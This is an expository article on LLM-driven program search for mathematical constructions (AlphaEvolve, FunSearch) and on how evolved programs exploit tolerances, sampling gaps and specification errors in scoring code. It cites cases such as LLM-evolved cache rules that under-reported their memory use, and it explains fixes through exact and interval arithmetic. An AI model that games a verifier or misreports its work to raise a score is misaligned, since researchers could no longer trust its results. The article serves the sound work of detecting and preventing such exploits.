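# How evolved programs exploit numerical tolerances and checking code in the search for mathematical constructions

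## How program search scores a mathematical construction, and where the score can be wrong

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the largest equal circles that fit in a square, the graph with the most edges and no triangle, or the function that minimizes some ratio of integrals. An explicit object of this kind is called a construction, and its existence proves a bound on the best possible value. Since 2023, researchers have looked for constructions by program search. A large language model rewrites computer programs, the programs produce constructions, and the system keeps the programs whose constructions score best. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applied this method to a wide range of problems in analysis, geometry and combinatorics.

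The score comes from a verifier (some sources say "evaluator"), ordinary code that runs each program, checks the construction it returns and computes a number. If the verifier contains an error, a program can score well because of it, and its construction may be worthless. Such a program or construction is called an exploit, though the term doesn't imply intention. A search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep exploits.

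### What a construction proves

Difference bases are a small example. A difference basis for the numbers 1 to n is a set of integers such that every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members of the set. Mathematicians want to know how small k²/n can get over all n, where k is the number of members in the set. Call that limit C. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 1 to 6 because 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. This proves that C is at most 16/6, or about 2.667, regardless of how the four numbers were found.

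The record before AlphaEvolve was a set of 128 integers that reaches 6,166, which gives an upper bound of 2.6571. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) showed AlphaEvolve code for a classical family, the Singer difference sets, and it then lowered the bound to 2.6390. There is also a proof that C is at least 2.434. No single set could prove this, because a lower bound is a statement about all sets. Program search therefore works only on the side of a problem where one example is enough to prove a bound.

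A faulty verifier might accept {0, 1, 4, 6} as a basis for 1 to 7. The set is nearly valid, since its differences include every number in that range except 7. Its score would be 16/7, about 2.286, which is impossible because it is below 2.434. No other set of four numbers would work either, because four numbers form only six pairs. Adding 7 to the set gives {0, 1, 4, 6, 7}, which does cover 1 to 7, but its ratio is 25/7, about 3.57, much worse than the bound we started from.

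Repairs sometimes take much less work. The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size. Georgiev and colleagues scored a configuration by the total overlap between its spheres. Because computers round numbers, they often can't reach a total of exactly zero, so the team looked for a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a short mathematical argument to show that the approximate configuration can be turned into an exact one. The tiny overlap makes this proof of the bound possible but is not itself a proof.

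### The loop

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies an initial program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also writes the verifier. From there, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any instructions or literature from the user.
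3. The language model replies with an edit, usually a passage of the existing code and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edit, which gives a child program.
5. The verifier runs the child, and the child goes into the database with its scores.

The search draws programs with better scores as parents more often, but the database also preserves some variety so that the population does not shrink to copies of one idea. The verifier for a mathematical problem is typically very simple. For example, if the user wants large graphs with a certain property, the verifier calls the evolved code to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

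Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. This is true only to the extent that the verifier is correct. A bad idea tends to die out if it scores low, but if it scores high it becomes a parent, and the next prompt presents it to the model as a successful program to improve on. An exploit that appears once can therefore spread through the population, and later edits may refine it.

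The verifier is also hard to write, though it is often short. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the system toward valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they had seen results.

### Search mode

In the first of two approaches, the evolved program outputs the construction directly. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, worked this way. The approach suits highly structured objects. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. A short program can describe the best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, but not most of the mediocre graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck. Searching among short programs therefore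 makes those mediocre graphs easier to avoid.

In search mode, the evolved program is a search procedure. It receives the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time (1,000 seconds in an example from Novikov and colleagues, 100 in one from Georgiev and colleagues), and its score is the score of the best construction it finds in that time. This is useful because calls to a language model are slow and expensive compared with checking a candidate, and one call yields a procedure that may try millions of candidates. Early in a run, the winning procedures tend to make broad moves. Later ones make small improvements, and the final construction often results from a series of quite different procedures. Nobody has to understand these procedures, because anyone can inspect the final construction.

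Search mode can expose the verifier to many more candidates. A program that outputs a construction directly gives the scoring code one candidate per model call, while a search procedure can call the scoring function as often as its time allows and use the results to raise the score. It can find a gap in the scoring code without any insight into how that code works. If a slight overlap between two circles raises the score, a plain numerical optimiser will move towards that overlap.

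### Rounding, tolerance and exact arithmetic

Most scientific code uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 decimal digits. It stores numbers in binary, where neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has a finite expansion, so the computer stores slightly rounded values for both.

Two sticks of lengths 0.1 and 0.2, laid end to end, fit exactly in a groove of length 0.3. But a computer using double precision evaluates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds 0.3, so it rejects the arrangement. Rounding can also make it accept an arrangement that doesn't fit. A stick of length 1 and a sliver of length 10⁻¹⁶ are too long for a groove of length 1, but the computed sum 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to exactly 1, so they pass the test.

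Wrong rejection is the more troublesome error in practice. In a good packing the circles touch, so a strict test would reject correct packings because of rounding in the last digit. Programmers therefore add a tolerance, the amount by which a construction may violate a constraint before the verifier rejects it. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the groove test becomes "total length at most 0.3 + 10⁻⁹", which accepts the two sticks but also accepts sticks that are too long by half a billionth.

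Rational arithmetic avoids the trade-off. It represents every number as a fraction of two integers and never rounds, so the test needs no tolerance: 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. It suits circle packings because the test for overlap needs no square root. Two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and radii r₁ and r₂ do not overlap if and only if (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)². Every ordinary floating-point number is itself a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so anyone can recheck the output of a floating-point search exactly. Rational arithmetic is slower, because the numerators and denominators grow with each operation. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower and more reliable one in rational arithmetic. A leaky verifier accepts some invalid constructions or gives valid ones too good a score.

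Fractions cannot represent √2, π or most values of a sine. Interval arithmetic can handle these by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that the true value must lie between them. For example, bounds of 1.41 and 1.42 on √2 prove that √2 < 1.5, but more digits are needed to decide whether √2 < 1.415. The input can also be a whole range. If x is between 0 and 1, then x² lies in [0, 1], x² − x in [−1, 1], and x² − x + 1 in [0, 2], so x² − x + 1 is never negative on that range. The estimate is crude, since the true minimum is 0.75, but one short calculation covers infinitely many values of x.

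Either method can produce a certificate, which is data that anyone can use to check, without rounding error, that a construction is valid and has the claimed value.

### Why a search uses up the slack

Let F be the set of valid constructions for some problem, and F(τ) the set that the verifier accepts with tolerance τ. Suppose that every valid construction passes. Then F(τ) contains all of F and usually more, and for any score s that the search tries to make large,

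max of s over F(τ) ≥ max of s over F.

A verifier with a tolerance accepts every valid construction and possibly some slightly invalid ones, so the best score it accepts is at least as high as the best valid score (or at least as low, when the aim is a small score). If the two scores are equal, the tolerance does no harm. In packing problems, however, an optimal solution meets some of its constraints exactly. If no circle in a packing of equal circles touched another circle or the wall, one could enlarge all the circles a little, so the packing would not be optimal. When the verifier loosens the constraints that an optimal packing meets exactly, the best score generally rises.

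Two equal circles in a square of side 1 show how much a tolerance can raise the score. In the best packing, the centres lie on a diagonal, and each circle touches two sides of the square and the other circle. The radius r satisfies √2(1 − 2r) = 2r, which gives r ≈ 0.292893. If the verifier allows the circles to overlap by τ and to extend past each wall by τ, the condition becomes √2(1 − 2r + 2τ) = 2r − τ, which gives r ≈ 0.292893 + 0.793τ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ therefore adds about 8 × 10⁻⁷ to the radius. No valid packing of two circles reaches this larger radius, so a search that reports it has found a point that is in F(τ) but not in F.

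Whether this matters depends on the size of the improvement. If a new construction beats the old record by a thousandth and the tolerance is a billionth, the tolerance is very unlikely to explain the gain, though the construction must still be repaired before it proves anything. But records in this field often improve by very little. For example, Novikov and colleagues reported lowering the bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A verifier with errors of a millionth or so could not by itself establish a gain of that size.

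A verifier can often be designed to need no tolerance. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, sketches one for equal circles in the unit square that accepts only the centres from the evolved program. It then computes the radius itself, as the smaller of the least distance from any centre to a side of the square and half the least distance between two centres. Because the program doesn't supply the radius, it can't exploit a tolerance by exaggerating it. The computed radius can still have a rounding error in its last digits, which the verifier can correct for by rounding down by a safe margin.

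### Three kinds of error

Tolerances are only one reason a verifier may accept an invalid construction. It helps to distinguish three kinds of error, because they need different fixes.

**Rounding and tolerance errors** are the errors described so far. The verifier tests the right condition, but its numbers are slightly inaccurate or the test includes a deliberate tolerance.

**Sampling errors** arise when a condition concerns infinitely many points but the verifier tests only finitely many. Suppose a function f must be non-negative between 0 and 1, and the code evaluates it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function f(x) = 1 − 3 sin²(10πx) equals 1 at all eleven points and −2 halfway between them. A grid twice as fine would reveal the negative values of this function, but not those of 1 − 3 sin²(20πx). Georgiev and colleagues say that one source of the "cheating phenomenon" in their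 experiments was a leaky verifier that replaced a global condition, such as positivity, with a discrete version. Numerical integration has the same weakness, since it estimates an area from a finite number of heights.

Checking a function on a grid can be part of a proof if there is a limit on how much the function can change between grid points. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value and neighbouring points are h apart, then a value of at least Lh/2 at every grid point guarantees that f is non-negative throughout. For the function above, L is 30π, about 94, and h is 0.1, so each grid value would have to be at least about 4.7. The grid values are only 1, so the test correctly rejects the function.

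**Specification errors** are formulas or code that do not express the problem, even if the arithmetic is correct. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a case outside mathematics, in which a language model evolved rules for choosing what to delete from a full computer cache. Each rule reported how much extra memory it used for bookkeeping, and the scoring code accepted this figure without checking it. After fifty rounds, the best rules seemed to beat the simplest rule, which deletes the oldest item first, by 3 to 5.1 per cent. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty rules under-reported their memory use, which accounted for part of the gain.

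Purely discrete problems can have specification errors too. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for methods that rebuild a graph from the smaller graphs left by deleting each vertex in turn. His early verifiers compared graphs by a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for any two graphs with the same structure. Some graphs with different structures also share a fingerprint, so a method could satisfy the verifier with the wrong graph. Bérczi replaced the fingerprints with exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs in his test set, once exploitation of the verifier had become what he called "a realistic failure mode".

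Rational arithmetic removes rounding and tolerance errors but not sampling errors, because a check at eleven points covers only those points, even if every value is exact. Interval arithmetic can deal with both kinds of error. No arithmetic fixes a specification error. For that, someone has to compare the code with the mathematical statement or prove the result independently of the code.

### Exploits before 2025

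Researchers in evolutionary computation, the older field in which programs or designs evolve by mutation and selection without a language model, already knew of such exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from the field, many of them about exploits. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. His simulator advanced their motion in discrete time steps, and errors built up during fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them energy from these errors and let them swim fast. This is similar to a sampling error. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The controllers produced forces so large that the stored number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored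 as a very gentle landing. GenProg, a program-repair system, responded to a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only whether the output was out of order.

Fixing one gap in the scoring did not always prevent another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next run's result violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

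A person could usually see these exploits, but a packing whose circles overlap by a ten-millionth of their radius looks just like a correct one.

FunSearch, which brought language models into this kind of mathematical search, mostly avoided numerical errors because solutions to the problems it became known for could be checked exactly. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced it as a language model paired with an automated evaluator that guards against hallucinations and incorrect ideas. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to cap sets, among other problems. A cap set is a collection of points, each written as a string of the digits 0, 1 and 2, with no three on a line. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, which a computer can check using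 small integers, without rounding. AlphaEvolve's problems in analysis and geometry involve functions on the real line and points with real coordinates, so the verifier has to approximate or do extra work to be exact.

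## The first AlphaEvolve experiments: functions that fooled numerical integration

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried with AlphaEvolve, Problem 6.6 in their paper, is about functions that overlap well with shifted copies of themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the team had gone through all 67 of the paper's problems by late May 2025, so this experiment took place earlier.

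For a non-negative function f on the real line, the overlap of f with a copy of itself shifted by t is

A(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx.

Mathematicians call A the autocorrelation of f. Problem 6.6 asks for the smallest constant C such that

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of A(t) ≤ C · (∫ f(x) dx)²

for every such f. (If f has negative values, the right-hand side uses the integral of |f|. Replacing f by |f| can only raise the overlaps, so non-negative functions are enough.) The natural score is the smallest overlap divided by the squared area. A single function with a ratio of 0.35 would prove that C is at least 0.35. The paper gives the known bounds as 0.37 ≤ C ≤ 0.411.

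### Where 0.37 and 0.411 come from

Barnard and Steinerberger (2019) proved both bounds in *Three Convolution Inequalities on the Real Line with Connections to Additive Combinatorics*. They posed the problem as a continuous version of difference bases. A difference basis has two elements that differ by k for every whole number k from 1 to n, while in the continuous version a function should have a large overlap with its shifted copy at every shift from 0 to 1.

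C is at most 1/2. The integral of the overlap over all shifts is the squared area, and A is symmetric, so the positive shifts account for half of it. The smallest overlap for shifts between 0 and 1 can't exceed the average there, which is at most half the squared area.

The bound of 0.411 needs the Fourier transform. Suppose f has area 1 and A(t) is at least m for every t from −1 to 1. Then A is a block of height m on that interval plus a non-negative remainder with area 1 − 2m. The Fourier transform of an autocorrelation is never negative. At frequency ξ the block contributes 2m · sin ξ/ξ and the remainder at most 1 − 2m, so

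2m · sin ξ/ξ + 1 − 2m ≥ 0 for every ξ.

The lowest value of sin ξ/ξ is about −0.2172, which gives m ≤ 1/(2 × 1.2172), or about 0.4108.

For the lower bound, Barnard and Steinerberger needed a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large at every shift. A very flat function has small products everywhere, and a single narrow peak stops overlapping with itself after a small shift. They chose f(x) = 1/√(1 − 4x²) between −1/2 and 1/2, which becomes infinite at both ends but has a finite area of π/2. As the shift approaches 1, the interval shared by the two copies shrinks, but their infinite ends meet there, so the overlap never falls below π/4. This gives a ratio of (π/4)/(π/2)² = 1/π, about 0.318. At middling shifts the overlap is above this minimum, so they reduced the function's height by a quarter in the middle half of the interval, which raised the ratio to about 0.379.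 They also remarked that they found it difficult to construct lower bounds numerically.

### The experiment

Georgiev and colleagues hadn't yet thought of search mode, so they asked AlphaEvolve for a function directly. To get more out of each call to the language model, they had the verifier apply simple transformations to the proposed function and score the thousands of resulting functions too. This worked poorly because their own fixed set of transformations restricted the search, but they later saw it as the precursor of search mode.

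The first experiments also allowed any kind of function. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration in the scoring code and received what the paper calls "impossibly high scores". Any score above 0.411 is impossible for this problem, because the Fourier argument covers every integrable function.

The paper doesn't name the integration routine, print any of the functions or report how high the scores went. This was clearly a sampling error, but the paper doesn't show how any particular function produced it. The thousands of variants may have made the error worse, because when a function's peaks nearly line up with the code's sample points, a small shift or stretch can line them up exactly.

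### An illustration with four samples

The following example is an illustration and not the reported exploit. Suppose a verifier samples f at x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, gives each sample a weight of 1/3, and tests only the shifts 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A program proposes a function with the values 1, 1, 0 and 1 at these points. The estimated area is 3/3 = 1, and the estimated overlaps are:

| Shift | Products of samples | Estimated overlap |
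|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1·0 + 1·1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1·1 | 1/3 |

The estimated ratio is 1/3. (The non-zero samples are at positions 0, 1 and 3, which form a difference basis for 1 to 3, so each positive shift finds exactly one pair.)

Whether 1/3 is correct depends on what f does between the samples, as two functions that give the verifier the same four numbers show. Suppose first that f equals 1 within 0.01 of the points 0, 1/3 and 1, and is zero everywhere else. If we shift this function by 1/6, none of its spikes meets another, so A(1/6) = 0. The true minimum is 0 and the function proves nothing. Now suppose f is a step function with bars of width 1/3, equal to 1 from 0 to 2/3 and from 1 to 4/3. Its overlap falls from 1 to 1/3 as the shift goes from 0 to 1/3, then stays at 1/3 up to shift 1. The ratio is 1/3, so this function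 proves that C ≥ 1/3.

So far the score is wrong but not impossible. It can become impossible if the verifier estimates the area from different points. This isn't far-fetched, because many library routines for integration choose their own sample points, and those for f need not match those for the product f(x)f(x + t). Say the code estimates the area from samples at 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 7/6, and the overlaps as before. Let f equal 1 from 0 to 4/3, except for three spikes of height M, each a millionth wide, that start at 0, 1/3 and 1. The samples for the area miss all three spikes and give 4/3, which is nearly right. The samples for the overlaps are M, M, 1 and M, so the smallest estimated overlap is M²/3, at shift 1. The estimated ratio is

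(M²/3) / (4/3)² = 3M²/16.

For M = 10, the score is 18.75, more than 45 times the proven maximum, while the true ratio is about 0.1875, the same as without the spikes. For M = 1,000, the score is 187,500. Taller spikes always score higher, so a search can easily keep raising its score by making them taller.

### Why step functions remove the error

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size. The program would then return a list of heights, and the verifier could compute the score without estimating the function's values between samples.

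Let f have heights a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ on n consecutive intervals of width h, and let it be zero elsewhere. If the shift is a whole number of widths, t = kh, then bar i lies exactly over bar i + k, and

A(kh) = h · Σ aᵢaᵢ₊ₖ,

where heights outside the list count as zero. Now take a shift between two grid points, t = (k + θ)h with θ between 0 and 1. A fraction 1 − θ of bar i lies over bar i + k and the remaining fraction θ lies over bar i + k + 1. Adding up over all bars gives

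A((k + θ)h) = (1 − θ) · A(kh) + θ · A((k + 1)h).

The autocorrelation is therefore a straight line between neighbouring grid shifts, and a straight line on an interval takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. If exactly N widths fit into the interval from 0 to 1, the smallest overlap over all shifts in that interval is the smallest of N + 1 finite sums, and the ratio is

N · min over 0 ≤ k ≤ N of Σ aᵢaᵢ₊ₖ / (Σ aᵢ)².

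The heights 1, 1, 0, 1 with N = 3 give 3 · 1/3² = 1/3, as before. The only error left is rounding, and repeating the sums in fractions would remove it.

By the same derivation, a verifier that used one evenly spaced grid with equal weights for both integrals, and tested every grid shift from 0 to 1, could have produced an impossible score only through rounding. With spikes at the grid points, it would have scored the wrong function, but the score would still have been the true ratio of some step function, and so at most 0.411. The routine in the original experiment must have worked differently, perhaps by using different points for the two integrals.

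Step functions cannot have smooth curves or infinite peaks, though they can approximate both on a fine grid. Very sharp peaks turn out to be useful. In October 2026, *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (Chen and Gu, 2026) raised the lower bound to 0.4103779, less than 0.0004 below the upper bound. The best explicitly certified value Chen and Gu knew of before was 0.39921. With help from ChatGPT and Codex, they built a function with a spike at 0 that is 10⁻¹⁰ wide and holds about 40 per cent of the area. The rest is a smooth curve that rises from zero at x ≈ 0.16 to its full height at x ≈ 0.84 and stays there until just past 1. The curve overlaps with itself at small shifts, and the spike overlaps with the high part of the curve at large shifts.

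Such a function is valid because Chen and Gu computed the overlaps as exact polynomials instead of sampling them, though a reader of the AlphaEvolve experiment might have taken it for another exploit. The extreme width isn't essential. Their formula guarantees a ratio above 0.409 even for a spike a thousandth wide, so a step function with a few thousand bars should get close to that. The second attempt that Georgiev and colleagues proposed would probably have beaten 0.37 comfortably.

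### The related autocorrelation problems

They did use step functions for the neighbouring problems in the paper. Problem 6.2 replaces f(x + t) by f(t − x), which turns the autocorrelation into the autoconvolution f∗f. The functions are non-negative and live on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and the question is how low the peak of f∗f can be compared with the squared area. A single function now proves an upper bound on the constant, and a low score is good. The argument about straight lines carries over, so the peak lies at a grid point. For n equal bars the score is

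2n · maxₖ (a∗a)ₖ / (Σ aᵢ)²,

where (a∗a)ₖ is the sum of all products aᵢaⱼ with i + j = k. A flat function scores 2. Program-search systems still used this formula in autumn 2026, among them *EvoDuet* (2026) and the system in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026).

Exact scoring matters more for this problem than for Problem 6.6, because a false result could easily have looked like a large discovery. When AlphaEvolve started on it, the constant was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992, so a false score of 1.45 from a leaky verifier would not have contradicted any theorem.

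The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives π/2, about 1.5708, which was once conjectured to be optimal, but step functions with only ten bars do better. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve about a Newton-type method from the earlier literature, and it evolved search procedures that reached 1.5032 with 600 bars. Damek Davis then tested a range of other optimization methods and did not improve on this. Later work has lowered the bound slightly. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, started from AlphaEvolve's function and reached 1.503133. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports 1.50286 with 30,000 bars, which was still the best upper bound listed in the public table *A curated collection of optimization constants* in late June 2026. The table marks barely verified bounds with an asterisk, and this one has none.

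Problem 6.3 asks how closely an autoconvolution g = f∗f can resemble a block, meaning a function that is constant on some set and zero elsewhere. The score is

∫ g² / (∫ g · max g),

which is at most 1, and a high score proves a lower bound on the constant. Here it isn't enough to know g at the grid points, because the score includes the integral of g². On a segment of width Δ where g runs in a straight line from u to v, that integral is Δ(u² + uv + v²)/3, the formula that *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* gives for its verifier. A coder in a hurry might average the squares at the two ends instead, which gives Δ(u² + v²)/2. This is too large by Δ(u − v)²/6. For a single bar, g is a triangle with grid values 0, 1, 0. Its true score is 2/3, but the shortcut gives 1, the theoretical maximum. With two equal bars the shortcut gives 0.75, and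 the true score is still 2/3. A finer grid helps when g is smooth, but the error stays large when g jumps up and down from one grid point to the next, and the best functions for this problem are very irregular.

The records have risen mostly with the number of bars. An older construction with 20 bars gave 0.88922, and AlphaEvolve's quick first attempt gave 0.8962 with 50. Boyer and Li (2025), in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality*, reached 0.9015 with 575 bars and a gradient method. They had found their function in November 2024, before AlphaEvolve's was public. Jaech and Joseph (2025), in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality*, then reached 0.9413 with 2,399 bars. After seeing Boyer and Li's result, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for longer. Within hours it also found gradient methods, and eventually reached 0.961 with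 50,000 bars. They expected more bars to raise the bound further.

This has happened, though the gains are small. *Improved Lower Bound on the Second Autocorrelation Inequality* describes how Together AI's agents doubled the number of bars to 100,000 and reached 0.961206. The same page mentions a higher claim of 0.96258 for another system, ImprovEvolve, but no explicit function was publicly available. Without the bar heights, outsiders can't repeat the calculation and have to trust the system's own verifier. In June 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* reported 0.9626 from a platform where agents improve on one another's submissions.

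The step-function method does not help prove the opposite bounds. *Dual-Agent Convex Relaxation* addresses those bounds for two autocorrelation constants with a different method and checks the results in interval arithmetic.

### Problem 6.4: inside or outside the maximum

Problem 6.4 is Problem 6.2 without the requirement that f be non-negative. The autoconvolution can now go below zero, so it matters where one puts the absolute value:

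(a) the maximum over t of |f∗f(t)|

(b) the absolute value of the maximum over t of f∗f(t)

Version (a) measures the largest deviation of f∗f from zero in either direction, while version (b) measures only its highest point. The absolute value in (b) has no effect, because f∗f is zero at t = ±1/2 and so its maximum is never negative. Under (b), f∗f can dip any distance below zero without affecting the result.

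Two bars with heights 4 and −3 show the difference. Their heights add up to 1, and their autoconvolution has the values 16, −24 and 9 at the grid points between its ends. With n = 2, the score is 4 · 24 = 96 under (a) and 4 · 16 = 64 under (b). Both scores are very poor, but the arithmetic is exact in each case, and the score under (a) is 50% higher.

AlphaEvolve's best values are 1.4688 for (a) and 1.4557 for (b), against previous records of 1.4993 and 1.4581. Wang and colleagues found that, because of a specification error, the second result was for the wrong inequality. The problem statement had the absolute value inside the maximum, but the AlphaEvolve code had it outside. When they scored the functions behind 1.4581 and 1.4557 with the formula from the statement, both values were substantially higher. Wang and Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, discussed the error in November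 2025 in an issue on Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve*, which includes the verification code for many of the problems.

The improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557 was still real, since both numbers are for (b). Georgiev and colleagues treat the two readings as separate constants in the 22 December 2025 version of their paper. Wang and colleagues used (a) in their own verifier and warn that their scores can't be compared with 1.4557. The maximum of f∗f is never more than its largest absolute value, so any upper bound proved under (a) also holds for (b). AlphaEvolve's 1.4688 is therefore an upper bound for both constants, while its 1.4557 is one only for (b).

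## May 2025: the exact checks behind AlphaEvolve's first published results

The bound of 1.4557 was among the results that accompanied AlphaEvolve's announcement. On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system had matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Its example of an improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The white paper by Novikov and colleagues, dated two days later, gives a short proof that this arrangement is valid. It also reports new matrix multiplication algorithms, for which the verifier removes rounding errors before scoring. The paper gives no exact check for most of its other numerical results.

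### Searching for 593 spheres

At most six coins can touch a seventh coin of the same size, and at most 12 balls can touch a thirteenth of the same size. These maximums are the kissing numbers in dimensions 2 and 3. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the record before AlphaEvolve was Ganzhinov's arrangement of 592 spheres.

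The number of spheres is a poor guide for a search, because it stays at 592 until someone finds a complete arrangement of 593. It is easier to start with 593 spheres that overlap and then reduce the overlap. Suppose that all spheres have radius 1, so that the centres c₁, …, c₅₉₃ of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the origin. Two outer spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, and the total overlap is

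L = Σ max(0, 2 − |cᵢ − cⱼ|),

where the sum runs over all 175,528 pairs. The arrangement is valid exactly when L is zero.

Georgiev and colleagues aimed for a total below about 10⁻²⁰, not zero. Touching spheres often need coordinates with infinitely many digits. In the plane, for example, the neighbour of (2, 0) in the arrangement of six circles is (1, √3), and the computer has to round √3. The search can move the points closer to their correct positions only as far as the computer's precision allows.

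The size of the remaining overlap depends on the number format and the formula. In double precision, the largest number below 2 is about 2 − 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a single overlapping pair adds at least 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to L. A total near 10⁻²⁰ therefore requires either more digits than double precision has or a formula that squares the overlaps, so that an overlap of 10⁻¹⁰ adds only 10⁻²⁰.

Even a computed total of exactly zero would not be a proof, since a distance just below 2 can round to 2.

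### The lemma

Novikov and colleagues' certificate consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The points don't have to lie at the same distance from the origin, because only their directions matter. A lemma in the paper connects them to the spheres:

*Let C be a finite set of points that does not contain the origin. If the smallest distance between two points of C is at least the largest distance of a point of C from the origin, then the directions of the points form a valid kissing configuration.*

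The proof uses the triangle formed by the origin and any two points x and y of C. The side from x to y is at least as long as each of the other two sides, and the largest angle in a triangle lies opposite the longest side, so the angle at the origin is at least as large as each of the other two angles. Since the three angles add up to 180°, the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Now consider the two points that lie in the same directions as x and y but at distance 2 from the origin. If the angle is 60°, they form an equilateral triangle with the origin and are 2 apart. If it is larger, they are further apart. Unit spheres centred at these new points therefore touch the central sphere and do not overlap.

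The proof in the white paper uses algebra, which also covers the case where x, y and the origin lie on one line. If ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product of x and y, then

2⟨x, y⟩ = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|² ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|.

The cosine of the angle is ⟨x, y⟩/(|x||y|), so it is at most 1/2. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) uses this inequality to define a kissing configuration as a set of points at distance 1 from the origin whose inner products are all at most 1/2.

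If the coordinates are whole numbers, so are all the squared distances. The verifier can compare the squares directly, without taking square roots or rounding.

The points (10, 0) and (3, 9) have squared distances of 100 and 90 from the origin, and their squared distance from each other is 7² + 9² = 130. Since 130 is more than 100, the angle between them at the origin must be at least 60°. (It is about 71.6°, but the check doesn't need this number.) Adding (−8, 6), (−8, −6) and (3, −9) leaves the largest squared distance from the origin at 100 and the smallest squared distance between two points at 130. These five points prove that at least five unit circles fit around a sixth.

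### Why the certificate needs slack

Six circles fit around a seventh, but no certificate of this kind can prove it. The six angles between neighbouring directions add up to 360°, so if each is at least 60°, each is exactly 60°. Both inequalities in the algebraic proof must then be equalities for any two neighbouring points, and the two points form an equilateral triangle with the origin.

No equilateral triangle in the plane has whole-number coordinates. If one did, with corners at (0, 0), (a, b) and (c, d), its area would be |ad − bc|/2, which is rational. But its area would also be √3/4 times the square of its side, which is irrational because the square of the side is a whole number.

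This obstacle is specific to the plane. In three dimensions, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) form an equilateral triangle with the origin. The twelve points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1 all have squared distance 2 from the origin, and the smallest squared distance between them is also 2. The lemma therefore proves that 12 spheres fit, even though each touches four others. A tight arrangement with enough structure can have a whole-number certificate. Rounding the coordinates of a numerically found arrangement without such structure is safe only when the spheres have a little room between them.

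Suppose all 593 points in dimension 11 lie at distance R from the origin and any two are at least (1 + s)R apart. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest whole number moves each point by at most √11/2, or about 1.66. This shortens the distance between two points by at most 3.32 and increases a point's distance from the origin by at most 1.66, so the lemma's condition still holds if sR is at least 5. With a slack of s = 10⁻⁹, scaling the arrangement up to R = 5 × 10⁹ before rounding is enough.

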